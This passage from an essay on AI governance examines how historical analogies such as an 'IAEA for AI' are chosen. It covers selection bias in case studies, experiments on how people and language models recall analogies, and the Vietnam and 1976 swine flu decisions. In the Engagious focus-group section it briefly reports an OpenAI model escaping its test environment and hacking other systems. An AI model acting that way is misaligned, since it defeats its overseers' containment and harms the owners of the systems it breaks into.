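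Among seven East Asian countries, the labour score accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample from across the developing world, it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones. Choosing countries by region had amounted to choosing them by outcome, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Geddes showed that the evidence for the theory depended on which countries one looked at, but she did not claim to have refuted it, since a test with more variables might still reveal an effect.

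The second was Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which explains the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. In Skocpol's account, a foreign military threat pushes officials to attempt reforms, a landed class with its own wealth and a share of power resists them, the old regime breaks up, and peasants in self-governing villages rebel. Skocpol included contrasting cases for the parts about landowners and villages, but none for the part about foreign threats. Geddes therefore looked for countries with the kind of landowners and villages the theory describes, and found nine in Latin America. She counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and also suffered invasion or lost territory, and allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. Her definition requires a more severe threat than France faced in the 1780s.

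Seven defeats led to no revolution. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the theory. Geddes concluded that Skocpol would have reached a different view of foreign threats if she had studied a broader range of cases.

The third re-test extended a study over time. The economist Albert Hirschman had argued that inflation can let rival groups fight over income without violence, and that the groups and their politicians eventually learn to stop. His case study of Chile ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% and 10% in the next two years. Geddes added the figures up to 1972 and found no sign of this learning. She attributed the two years of low inflation to the stabilisation policy of a conservative president who had won office with 31% of the vote. A study of AI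 policy that ends with this year's agreement could also mistake a short-lived change for a lasting one.

### When the charge of bias misfires

Collier and Mahoney reply to each of these re-tests. They agree that selection bias is common and potentially serious, but they think critics have used the term for other kinds of problems.

In statistics, selecting on the outcome usually makes a real cause look weaker. Collier and Mahoney illustrate this with invented data on regions' civic-mindedness and government performance. Across all the regions, each extra point of civic-mindedness goes with 0.77 points of performance. Among regions that score at least 120 out of 200 for performance, the figure drops to 0.18. A region with little civic-mindedness can enter this group only if something else raised its performance, so within the group civic-mindedness seems to matter little. Geddes's result for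 East Asia went the other way, with a stronger link between repression and growth among the fast growers. Collier and Mahoney therefore doubt that selection bias explains it. They also argue that her comparison of the more advanced countries left out three of the seven East Asian ones, and that she could have classified Chile, Argentina and Uruguay differently. With these changes, they expect a substantial link between repression and growth to return.

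Part of this dispute is about what to call selection bias. Geddes distinguished the statistician's mistake of missing a real cause from a mistake at least as common in case studies, assuming that whatever the successes share must have caused them. Collier and Mahoney call the second a lack of variance and don't regard it as bias in the strict sense. Inferring from five successes that union-busting works is an error under either name.

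Their objection about Skocpol has more substance. Skocpol had limited the theory to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had set aside Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952. Geddes's nine countries were all former colonies, so if revolutions there have different causes, her test doesn't count against the theory. An advocate of the nuclear analogy can defend it in a similar way, by dismissing failures in other fields on the grounds that nuclear weapons or the Cold War were unique. But that uniqueness is also a reason to doubt that the lesson applies to AI.

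Sekhon disagrees with Geddes for another reason. Geddes tested whether defeat always leads to revolution, or whether revolution always requires defeat, but defeat might only make revolution more likely. By her own count, a revolution followed one defeat in eight. Sekhon divided the remaining history of these countries into 20-year periods and estimated that a revolution occurred in between one in 18 and one in 34 of them. The data could therefore support Skocpol, but the support is weak because it rests on Bolivia alone. If defeat made no difference and the three revolutions fell at random among all the periods, with or without a defeat, at least one would follow a defeat between about 28% and 46% of the time. Bolivia's revolution also came 17 years after its defeat, so with a 15-year limit, no revolution would have counted as following a defeat.

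The charge against Hirschman is the weakest of the three. Geddes quoted his conclusion with an ellipsis, and Collier and Mahoney report that the omitted sentence allows for the opposite interpretation, in which the groups don't learn and "nothing is resolved". They add that stopping a study at an unlucky moment can mislead in either direction, so it creates a risk of error but not a systematic bias.

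Whether a selection of cases is faulty also depends on the question. George and Smoke wanted to explain why deterrence fails in different ways, and failures are the right cases for that. But at a couple of points they also present their cases as a test of deterrence theory in general, and Collier and Mahoney think the criticism applies there. Extreme cases tend to have several unusual things going on at once, so a historian who studies them closely will find a complicated explanation and may wrongly assume that it also holds for ordinary cases. Closer study of the same cases does not solve this problem. Even an excellent history of the IAEA, which is an unusual agency, would not show whether its explanation holds for ordinary ones.

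### Simulated cases with a known answer

Methodologists cannot check selection rules against a known right answer in real history, so they have also tested them on computer-generated data. Seawright and Gerring tested random selection by generating values between 0 and 1 with a true average of 0.5, then drawing 500 random samples of five cases and 500 of a thousand. The overall means were close to 0.5 for both sizes, at 0.508 and 0.499. But the averages of the small samples had a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.009 for the large ones, so roughly a third of the samples of five would have an average below 0.37 or above 0.63. Random selection protects against bias, but a single small sample can easily be misleading.

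Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, tested eleven rules for choosing two cases. In their simulated world, each case's outcome (y) is the sum of a suspected cause (x), one background condition (z) and random noise:

y = x + z + noise

An extra unit of x therefore adds one unit to y, so the correct estimate of the effect is 1. A simulated researcher picks two cases from a pool and estimates the effect by dividing the difference in their outcomes by the difference in the suspected cause, (y₁ − y₂) / (x₁ − x₂). The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) over 1,000 simulated pools for six of the rules.

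| Rule for choosing the two cases | Error, pool of 20 | Error, pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause as different as possible, background as similar as possible | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Cause as different as possible | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Cause and outcome as different as possible, background as similar as possible | 2.93 | 1.56 |
| Background as similar as possible | 23.4 | 6.9 |
| Outcome as different as possible | 65.1 | 12.8 |
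| Random choice | 9.1 | 17.3 |

The rule in the top row is essentially the most-similar design. Its estimates were several times worse when it also used information about the outcome, and Plümper and colleagues advise researchers to ignore the outcome when choosing cases.

The very large errors arise when two cases have almost the same value of x, because the estimate then involves dividing by a number close to zero and can come out in the hundreds. Under the last three rules this happens often enough that the theoretical error is infinite, so those figures would not stabilize however many pools one simulated. The table supports the claim that these rules are much worse than the top two, but it doesn't show whether random choice is better or worse than choosing on the outcome.

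The formula also shows the problem with collecting only cases that share a feature. If two technologies are equally dual-use, the difference in x is zero and the formula gives no estimate of the effect of being dual-use. A second dual-use case could add a lot of detail to the account of the IAEA without providing any information about that effect.

Even the best rules did well only under favourable conditions. When the suspected cause and the background condition were closely correlated (0.9), the error of the rule in the top row roughly doubled, from 0.36 to 0.71. When the cause varied much less than the background condition, the error reached 1.29, larger than the effect. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one estimate in five would get the direction of the effect wrong. The better rules' errors also roughly doubled when the outcome could take only two values, such as "control worked"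 and "control failed". People usually describe the cases they cite for AI in this way.

A larger pool helped the top two rules in the table, but every simulated case followed the same equation. In history, a longer list of candidates usually includes more cases that work differently, which Plümper and colleagues say could cancel the gain. Historians also have to guess which background conditions matter. Random choice becomes more competitive when researchers can study more than two cases. Michael Herron and Kevin Quinn found that it outperformed most other methods with as few as five or seven cases.

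### What researchers do in practice

Published researchers often don't follow any of these rules. Seawright and Gerring say that scholars choose cases mainly for practical reasons, such as time, money, expertise and access, and may also favour cases that are prominent in the literature. Goertz and Haggard surveyed books that three university presses published between 2015 and 2020, and discussed more than 50 studies that tried to cover most or all cases of some kind. Almost none cited work on method to justify the design, and none drew a random sample.

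Qualitative and quantitative researchers also disagree about how to choose cases. According to Mahoney and Goertz, qualitative researchers favour positive cases, where the outcome occurred, and keep the scope narrow so that the same causes are likely to apply to every case. Quantitative researchers prefer a broad scope because it gives them more cases. People who argue from history about AI policy often combine the weaknesses of both approaches by drawing a conclusion from one positive case about a technology far outside that case's original scope.

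The debate has changed since 1990. Seawright, writing alone, reports that other scholars disputed the early charges of selection bias and that specialists in qualitative methods no longer pay them much attention. A more recent criticism is that comparing a few cases can't establish causes, because the necessary assumptions are implausible and statistical methods work better. If it is right, that is a problem for AI governance, which will never have enough comparable agencies for statistical analysis. But even Geddes, who wanted stricter standards, thought studies of cases chosen for their outcome were ideal for tracing in detail how something happened and for suggesting causes that others could then test.

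Seawright and Gerring advise people who have already chosen a case for convenience to work out afterwards how it compares with the rest of the population of cases. An advocate of an IAEA for AI could do this and still keep the analogy. They would list the other international bodies that governments set up, or tried to set up, to control a dangerous technology, and say how the IAEA differs from most of them.

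## Experiments on how people and language models pick analogies

Advocates have to think of the other agencies that governments set up, or tried to set up, before they can list them. Psychologists have run experiments since about 1980 on how people come up with past cases, and computer scientists have more recently given language models the same task. Few of these experiments concern AI policy, but they help explain why people discussing it keep citing the same few precedents.

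### Which cases come to mind

The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one student in ten works this out unaided.

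Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it contain mines that only a large force would set off, so the general sends small groups down many roads and they arrive together. Only about three in ten of these students solved the puzzle. When Gick and Holyoak told students that the story might help, about three-quarters did. The students could use the analogy, but most didn't notice it on their own. In later experiments, published in 1983, people who had compared two such stories were more likely to solve the puzzle without a hint, probably because the comparison made the shared plan stand out from details such as armies and roads.

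Officials who work on AI have no experimenter to give them a hint, so if the most useful precedent is in shipping insurance or river water allocation, they have to notice the connection themselves.

Gentner, who developed structure-mapping theory, also tested what brings a memory to mind. In 1993 she, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus had people read a set of short stories. About a week later, the same people read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. In one old story, a hawk gives some of her feathers to a hunter, who promises in return never to shoot at hawks. In one possible new story, with the same plot but different characters, a country that makes advanced computers offers to sell some to a warlike neighbour, which then promises not to attack. In another, with similar characters but a different plot, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who then shoots her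 with a bolt that carries them.

Stories with similar characters reminded people of the original stories much more often than stories with the same plot did. But when asked how soundly one could reason from one story to the other, people rated the pairs with the same plot higher, and they often gave low marks to the matches they had recalled themselves.

If this holds outside the laboratory, people are worse at finding analogies than at judging them. That is a reason to draw candidates from a reference book or database, then use human judgement to choose among them. It is also a reason to be suspicious when the first precedent that comes to mind for a dangerous new technology is a famous one, such as nuclear weapons.

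### Irrelevant details in an invented crisis

Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) describes three studies that tested whether a chance resemblance can also change what people recommend. In one, 42 political science students read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive state was threatening a small democracy, and then said what the United States should do.

Gilovich gave all the students the same essential facts but varied details that should not have mattered. In the versions that recalled the 1930s, officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, the president came from New York, as Franklin Roosevelt did, and refugees fled in railway boxcars. In the versions that recalled Vietnam, the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, which shares its name with the secretary of state during that war, the president came from Texas, as Lyndon Johnson did, and refugees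 fled in small boats. Students who read the 1930s details recommended a more forceful response than those who read the Vietnam details. This fits the usual lesson of the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, a year before world war began.

The other two studies were about American football. Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college coaches to rate hypothetical college players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played the same position. Judging young players is part of a coach's job, so expertise evidently did not prevent the error.

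The samples are very small. If the 42 students had been split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups would have needed to be at least 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual level, which is fairly large for a study of this kind. If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, the experiment would have missed it about two times in three. Small studies that do reach significance therefore tend to exaggerate even real effects.

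Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the crisis study. The closest work is a set of four experiments by Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*. In two of them, participants read that either the harsh Versailles Treaty of 1919 or the lenient Munich Agreement had helped to cause the Second World War. Then, in what they thought was a separate study, they read a made-up newspaper article about the nuclear deal with Iran, which described the American negotiators as either uncompromising or conciliatory. If people apply the lessons of history, those who had read about Versailles should expect the uncompromising approach to end badly, and those who had read about Munich should expect the same of the conciliatory one.

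Participants rated Iran's likely behaviour on a scale from −100 to 100, where higher scores meant a more peaceful outcome. Among 132 students, mostly Belgian, the average was about 12 points lower when American policy matched the mistake in the history lesson. The second experiment repeated the first with 392 British adults, and the two averages were almost identical.

Across all four experiments, which also covered Italy's part in the fight against Islamic State and the Catalan independence referendum, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations. A two-group experiment would need nearly 5,000 people to detect an effect that small four times out of five. The effect tended to be larger, at about 0.24, among people who knew relatively little about the current situation.

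These experiments differ from Gilovich's in a way that could explain their weaker result. Ghilani and colleagues used real events, about which many participants already had opinions, whereas Gilovich's participants could know nothing about his crisis beyond what they were told. The two sets of results would be consistent if people rely on analogies mainly when they have little other information. If so, analogies should influence AI governance more than most fields, since even specialists know little about how an international agency for AI would work. But the evidence for this pattern is thin, because Ghilani and colleagues noticed it in their data before they predicted it for the later experiments.

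### Asking for more than one case

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked in a small team designing a school course on decision-making. The members estimated that preparing their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, who had long experience of such projects, to think of similar ones. The colleague recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Their own project took eight years. Like the students with the fortress story, the colleague had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it until someone asked.

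*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells this story and turns the question into a procedure. An expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the present one, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case's outcome to one on a list of possible outcomes for the present case. An administrator, not the expert, then takes the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

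They tried this on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts would not recognise them. In one, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Others included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a sit-in by artists at a gallery. For each, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes.

| Basis of the forecast | Average accuracy | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
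| Chance | 28% | n/a |
| Unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% | 97 |
| Expert named one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| Expert named two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

The experts did barely better than chance using their own judgement and noticeably better using the procedure. Structured forecasts did best on the dispute over the dam (92% against 50%), but they would still lead by 39% to 29% without that dispute. They were worse only on the nurses' dispute. With eight conflicts, the result is still uncertain. If the procedure made no difference, a lead this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and a gap this large in either direction about 9% of the time.

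The 56% figure needs more caution, because Green and Armstrong did not randomly assign experts to name one analogy or several. People who can think of several similar cases may understand the problem better. If so, asking someone who has only one analogy for a second would not help much. But experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less experience, so general expertise is not an obvious explanation.

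Green and Armstrong also tried four rules that used all the analogies an expert had named, for example by taking the outcome that most of them shared. These rules were right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for using only the closest analogy. The experts named only about two analogies per conflict, from memory, so this result does not test the advice to count outcomes across a full pool of candidate cases instead of relying on one.

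After listing their analogies, the experts also made forecasts, which contradicted the analogies in 22 cases. In those cases, the forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time. An advocate who draws up a fair list of precedents may therefore gain little if they then ignore it.

The procedure is harder to apply to an IAEA for AI. The nurses' dispute had three possible outcomes and was over within months. Nobody has a short list of possible outcomes for an AI agency, and the actual outcome might not be known for decades. Direct experience is also rare, because few people have helped to found an international inspectorate.

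### Language models as a source of cases

Language models can easily recall obscure events, since their training text covers far more history than any official has read. *Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can find good analogies for a given event. One test set had 20 well-known comparisons with an accepted answer, such as the Covid-19 pandemic and the influenza pandemic of 1918. Since models may have memorised these, the researchers added 160 events without a standard answer, taken from an online collection and sorted into war, politics, culture and society, and economy.

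To score an analogy, they had GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, summarise both events under four headings: topic, background, process and result. GPT-4 then rated how similar the two summaries were in their underlying ideas, from 1 to 4. Separately, a program measured how many words the summaries had in common. The score adds up the four headings:

score = Σ weight × similarity of ideas × max(0.35 − similarity of wording, 0)

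A pair of events scores well if their ideas match but their wording differs. The score roughly expresses the distinction between structural and surface similarity as arithmetic. A heading adds nothing to the score once the overlap in wording reaches 0.35.

Li and colleagues chose the weights by comparing the formula's scores with rankings by three people from a university history department. The best match gave topic a weight of 0.5, background 1, and process and result 2 each. With these weights, the correlation between the scores and the human rankings was a little over 0.7. This probably overstates how well the formula matches human rankings, because the researchers used the same small set of analogies, four for each of the 20 well-known events, both to choose the weights and to measure the agreement.

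The simplest method picked the event whose description was closest in wording and meaning to the target's, as measured by a program that turns text into numbers. The most elaborate method had one module propose five candidates, checked on Wikipedia that they existed, and had another module accept one or send the whole list back. On the 160 events, GPT-3.5 scored 3.64 with the simplest method, 3.69 when simply asked for an analogy, and 3.93 with the most elaborate method. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did about as well. The differences are modest given that a perfect score would be 7.7, though the human judges also ranked the most elaborate method highest.

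The second module sent the candidates back in only about one case in ten, and not much more often when the list had a single entry. People likewise accept a single candidate when they stop at the first plausible precedent.

Both models are now well out of date, and a current one would probably name better events and invent fewer. But a better model would not fix a problem in the scoring, where "result" carries more than a third of the total weight. Li and colleagues could give it that weight because every event in their tests was already over. Nobody knows the result of AI governance, so anyone using the formula would have to fill in an expected result based on their own hopes or fears. The formula would then favour past cases that ended that way, which is selection on the outcome. Leaving out "result" would give "process" 57% of the weight, and the process is only partly known as well.

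The user's description of the target also affects which analogy a model suggests. When Li and colleagues described the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 as a protest by people who felt unheard, the model suggested the storming of the Bastille. When they described it as a riot to overturn a legitimate election, it suggested the Reichstag fire, after which the Nazis suspended civil liberties. The description did not always change the analogy. For Edward Snowden's leaks, the model suggested the Pentagon Papers whether the text presented him as a defender of privacy or as a traitor. Even so, a person who asks a model for precedents to "a dual-use technology at the centre of a great-power race" has already narrowed the choice considerably, and the model will probably suggest nuclear weapons.

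Li and colleagues also scored only the events that models named, not the reasons for choosing them. In a policy debate, one would want to check those reasons.

### Whether a precedent wins support

Other experiments test whether analogies persuade the public. In the largest, *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three surveys with a total of 4,444 Americans. Each respondent read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's response. In some versions, the president justified the response with a historical case, such as Munich for a strong military response to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, or the Cuban missile crisis for a blockade of a Chinese base in Panama.

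On average, the analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, and the share who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points. Its largest effect was on the president's image, with positive ratings of qualities such as competence and knowledge rising by 14.2 points. A speaker who mentions the IAEA may likewise gain credit for knowing some history, whether or not the comparison is good.

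The effect was much the same for Democrats and Republicans, and for hawks and doves. However, analogies to the Vietnam and Philippine-American wars had no clear effect. They were arguments against overthrowing Iran's government, but did not directly support the limited strike that the president chose. In the last survey, Blair and colleagues found that the Munich analogy worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than the recommendation of government experts. None of the surveys compared an apt analogy with a misleading one for the same policy, so they do not show whether the public can tell the two apart.

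There seems to be no published experiment in which people read that AI is like nuclear technology, aviation or genetic engineering and then say how strictly governments should regulate it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest in form. It reports a survey of 7,867 American adults, conducted in 2022 and 2023, that measured support for specific policies, including a federal department of AI. But its comparisons were with things like amplifiers and shredders, to illustrate how AI reproduces bias, and not with precedents for governing a technology.

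Short texts can also change opinions about AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. A nuclear comparison might raise support by making AI seem more dangerous. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to favour regulating it. That is only a correlation, and support was already strong in all seven countries, so a comparison might not raise it much further.

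In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal focus groups (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies did not persuade conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the second, conservatives found the risk plausible after the script described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Participants drew their own comparisons from films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, though Engagious notes that its script mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted them. The groups were small and the firm changed several parts of the script between rounds, so it is unclear how much of the shift was due to the incident.

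Researchers could test the nuclear comparison with the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which people gave their views on AI, read a packet that described an AI system in either human-like or plain language, and gave their views again. The packets could instead describe one proposal for an AI agency, with some groups also reading about a precedent (the IAEA, the failed Baruch Plan or fertiliser controls) and one group reading about none. If support rose equally with the IAEA and with fertiliser, that would suggest that any precedent raises support. A version that also explained why nuclear inspection worked could show whether the reason affects people's support.

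### From the laboratory to a ministry

The main strength of these experiments is that the researchers control what differs between groups. Students who read about Churchill Hall had the same relevant facts as those who read about Dean Rusk Hall, so if their advice differed by more than chance would explain, irrelevant details such as the hall's name were responsible. But such experiments show only that these details can influence a recommendation, not how often they do in a government, where officials have weeks to decide, colleagues who disagree and files on the actual country.

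Laboratory tasks may also understate how well people use analogies. The students who missed the fortress story were trying to recall someone else's case, which they had little reason to remember. People who invent their own analogies seem to do better. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked students for analogies that would support one side in the debate over Canada's budget deficit. Most of the analogies came from fields far from politics and economics, and resembled the deficit problem more in structure than in subject. Ghilani and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people do match causes when they argue about politics. Advocates of an IAEA for AI are also choosing an analogy to support a position, so theirs might be better than the recall experiments imply. But people who set out to support a conclusion have little reason to look for cases that count against it.

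It's also unclear whether students and survey panels behave like ministers. Blair and colleagues expect their findings to hold for elites, because the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found that experiments usually give similar results with the public and with elites. Gilovich's results with coaches also support this expectation. But a minister who chooses a precedent must also defend it to parliament and allies, and no survey reproduces that.

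There is a correct way to apply the fortress story, and Green and Armstrong knew how their eight conflicts had ended. Most policy analogies have no such known answer at the time, so it is much easier to measure whether a comparison persuades people than whether it leads them to a good decision. A survey also cannot show whether an official believed an analogy before choosing a policy or picked it afterwards to win support for the choice. Finding that out requires reading what officials wrote and said to each other while they were deciding.

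## How governments have picked analogies: Vietnam and the 1976 swine flu

Researchers have enough memos, minutes and willing witnesses from two American decisions to trace historical analogies from the people who raised them to the final policy. In 1965 the United States went to war in Vietnam while its leaders compared the conflict with Korea, Munich and France's defeat in Vietnam. In 1976 it set out to vaccinate its whole population against a flu virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic.

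### Three precedents for Vietnam

President Lyndon Johnson decided in February 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and in July to send ground troops on a large scale. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) reconstructed both decisions from declassified documents and interviews with senior officials. Khong thinks three past events mattered most: the Korean War, the Munich Agreement, and the siege of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communist forces defeated the French in 1954. On this account, officials use an analogy to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a response. They also use it to estimate whether each option would work, whether it would be right, and how dangerous it would be.

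Officials used Munich mainly to judge the stakes. They reasoned that Britain and France had brought on a world war by giving way to Hitler, so giving way in Vietnam would lead to a larger war later. Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, quotes a note that Johnson wrote to himself while making up his mind: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that the comparison was wrong. The lesson depends on the claim that firmness in 1938 would have stopped Hitler, which nobody can check. Khong thinks this is part of its appeal, because the person using it can decide what would have happened.

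Officials cited Korea more than any other precedent, and they drew more from it. In 1950 communist North Korea invaded the South, and an American-led force under the United Nations flag drove the invaders back. Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea concluded that the war was an invasion rather than a civil war, that the United States was right to resist, and that American troops could save the South. China had entered the Korean War in late 1950, after the American-led force advanced towards the Chinese border, so Johnson's advisers wanted to use enough force to save South Vietnam but apply it gradually enough to keep China out.

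George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, was the main user of the Dien Bien Phu analogy. He opposed the escalation because he expected the Americans to end up like the French, stuck in a guerrilla war that a Western army could not win. In an October 1964 memo, he also listed how Vietnam differed from Korea. In Korea, the United States had a UN mandate, allied troops and a stable local government to defend, and a large army had openly crossed the border. In Vietnam, it had no mandate, the government in Saigon kept changing, and the enemy were mostly guerrillas.

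In a June 1965 memo, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued that the French experience was not a useful analogy because France had been a colonial power with weak governments and an unpopular war at home. These differences were real, but Ball's equally specific list of differences from Korea changed few minds. The administration looked much harder for disanalogies in the precedent that counted against its policy than in the ones that supported it. More than 50,000 American soldiers and, according to Khong, millions of Vietnamese died in the war, which the United States lost.

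### Did the analogies cause the decision?

Sceptics think this account overstates the influence of analogies, because leaders can settle on a policy for other reasons and then pick whichever past event makes it look wise. Jeffrey Record, in *Making War, Thinking History* (2002), describes occasions when presidents used analogies to rally the public behind action they had already decided to take. But he also believes that reasoning from the past has significantly influenced American foreign policy since the Second World War.

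Khong replies that officials raised Korea and Munich in closed meetings and secret memos, where they had no public to persuade. This helps his case, although an adviser in a closed meeting may still be trying to persuade the president. Johnson's note about Thailand had no audience, so it is harder to explain as an attempt to persuade others, though he might have been reassuring himself.

Khong's better argument is about the kind of war Johnson chose. In July 1965 Johnson described five options to his advisers. He could attack the North with everything available, leave Vietnam, keep troops at their current level, call up the reserves and put the country on a war footing, or send the troops his commanders wanted without a war footing. He chose the last. A general wish to resist communism, or to avoid another Munich, would fit several of these options. Khong argues that Korea explains why Johnson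 chose this one, because it led officials to hope that ground troops would succeed and to fear that an all-out attack would bring in China.

This is a stronger test than counting how often officials mentioned Korea, because the analogy could have failed it, and the analogy passes only in part. The political scientist Larry Berman argues that Johnson avoided a war footing because a debate in Congress would have endangered his domestic reforms. The Korean analogy can't easily explain that part of the choice, since President Truman did call up reserves for the Korean War. It explains more convincingly why Johnson limited the attacks on the North.

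Leaders sometimes use different analogies in private and in public. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, President George W. Bush complained to advisers the day after the September 11 attacks in 2001 that they were wrongly thinking of the Gulf War. Bush had Vietnam in mind, because he expected a long conflict and wanted to prepare the public for one. In a speech that December, he compared the terrorists to fascists, who could not be appeased. Historians can probably learn more about his planning from the private comparison, and more about what he thought would persuade people from the public one.

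*"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), by the historian Ernest May, covers American planning during the Second World War, the early Cold War, Korea and Vietnam. May found that beliefs about history often influence foreign policymakers, who usually use history badly but could use it better. They tend to take the first parallel that comes to mind, as people do in experiments, and rarely look for others or ask how the parallel might mislead them.

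May's best evidence that analogies influence decisions comes from the start of the Korean War. Before June 1950, American military planners had judged that South Korea had little strategic value, but Truman decided to defend it within days of the invasion. He later recalled thinking of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, which Japan, Italy and Germany had seized in the 1930s without resistance from the democracies. South Korea's strategic value had not changed, so something else must explain the reversal. The memory of the 1930s could, but so could the shock of an open invasion, and Truman's recollection comes from memoirs in which he was defending his record.

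### From four sick soldiers to a national programme

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu, and one died after an overnight hike. Most had Victoria flu, the usual strain at the time. In February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, found a virus normally confined to pigs in four of the recruits, including the one who died. The virus's surface proteins resembled those of the virus that scientists believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

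The immune system recognises flu by its surface proteins, so this likeness meant that people under 50, who had never been exposed to such a virus, would have no specific protection. But nobody could tell from the proteins how deadly the virus was. This type of flu was mild when it was last known to circulate in people, in the 1920s. Bacterial pneumonia also caused many of the 1918 deaths, and doctors in 1976 could treat it with antibiotics. The shared proteins were therefore a good reason to expect many infections if the virus spread, but a poor reason to expect another 1918.

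*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the US health department, traces how the warning moved up through the government. On March 10, 1976, the CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met to discuss the virus. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not share these estimates with each other. They also did not expect an exact repeat of the 1918 pandemic.

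On March 13, 1976, David Sencer, the CDC's director, completed a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. He listed among the facts that the new virus was related to the 1918 virus, which had killed 450,000 Americans, but he never wrote that the new outbreak would be as severe. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that projections showed it killing a million Americans in 1976.

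The severity of 1918 had thus entered the forecast without any new evidence about the virus. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of spread and a separate 2% chance of great severity make "exceedingly long odds". The combined chance is one in 2,500, and it would be one in 25 even if each chance were 20%.

Personal memories helped keep officials thinking about 1918. When Mathews's staff heard about the virus, they spent much of their meeting telling stories of that year. Theodore Cooper, the department's top health official, had heard grim accounts from his father, a physician. Mathews sent a new history of the 1918 pandemic to colleagues and to President Gerald Ford.

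On March 24, Ford met a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. Ford then asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child". Several experts later said they had thought the decision was already made and that they were there as props. Neustadt and Fineberg write that Ford sincerely wanted the experts' advice, and they reject the common suspicion that he acted to help his election campaign.

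Vaccinations began on October 1, and more than 40 million civilians received the vaccine within eleven weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The epidemic never came, and doctors found one case of swine flu that autumn, in Missouri, apart from people who had caught the virus from pigs.

In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. Other reports followed, and the government suspended the programme on December 16. Investigators found 1,098 people who had developed the syndrome between October and January, according to *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979). Of these, 532 had recently been vaccinated and 543 had not. Far more Americans were unvaccinated than vaccinated, so the rate among vaccinated people was much higher.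 The study estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would be roughly 400 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million.

### The questions nobody answered

At the March 10 meeting, Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's outside advisers, asked what evidence about the disease would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A New York Times reporter who was there remembered the question and said nobody answered it. Alexander spoke mildly and had a reputation for caution, and some of the other advisers barely remembered his question. Nobody invited him to the meeting with Ford.

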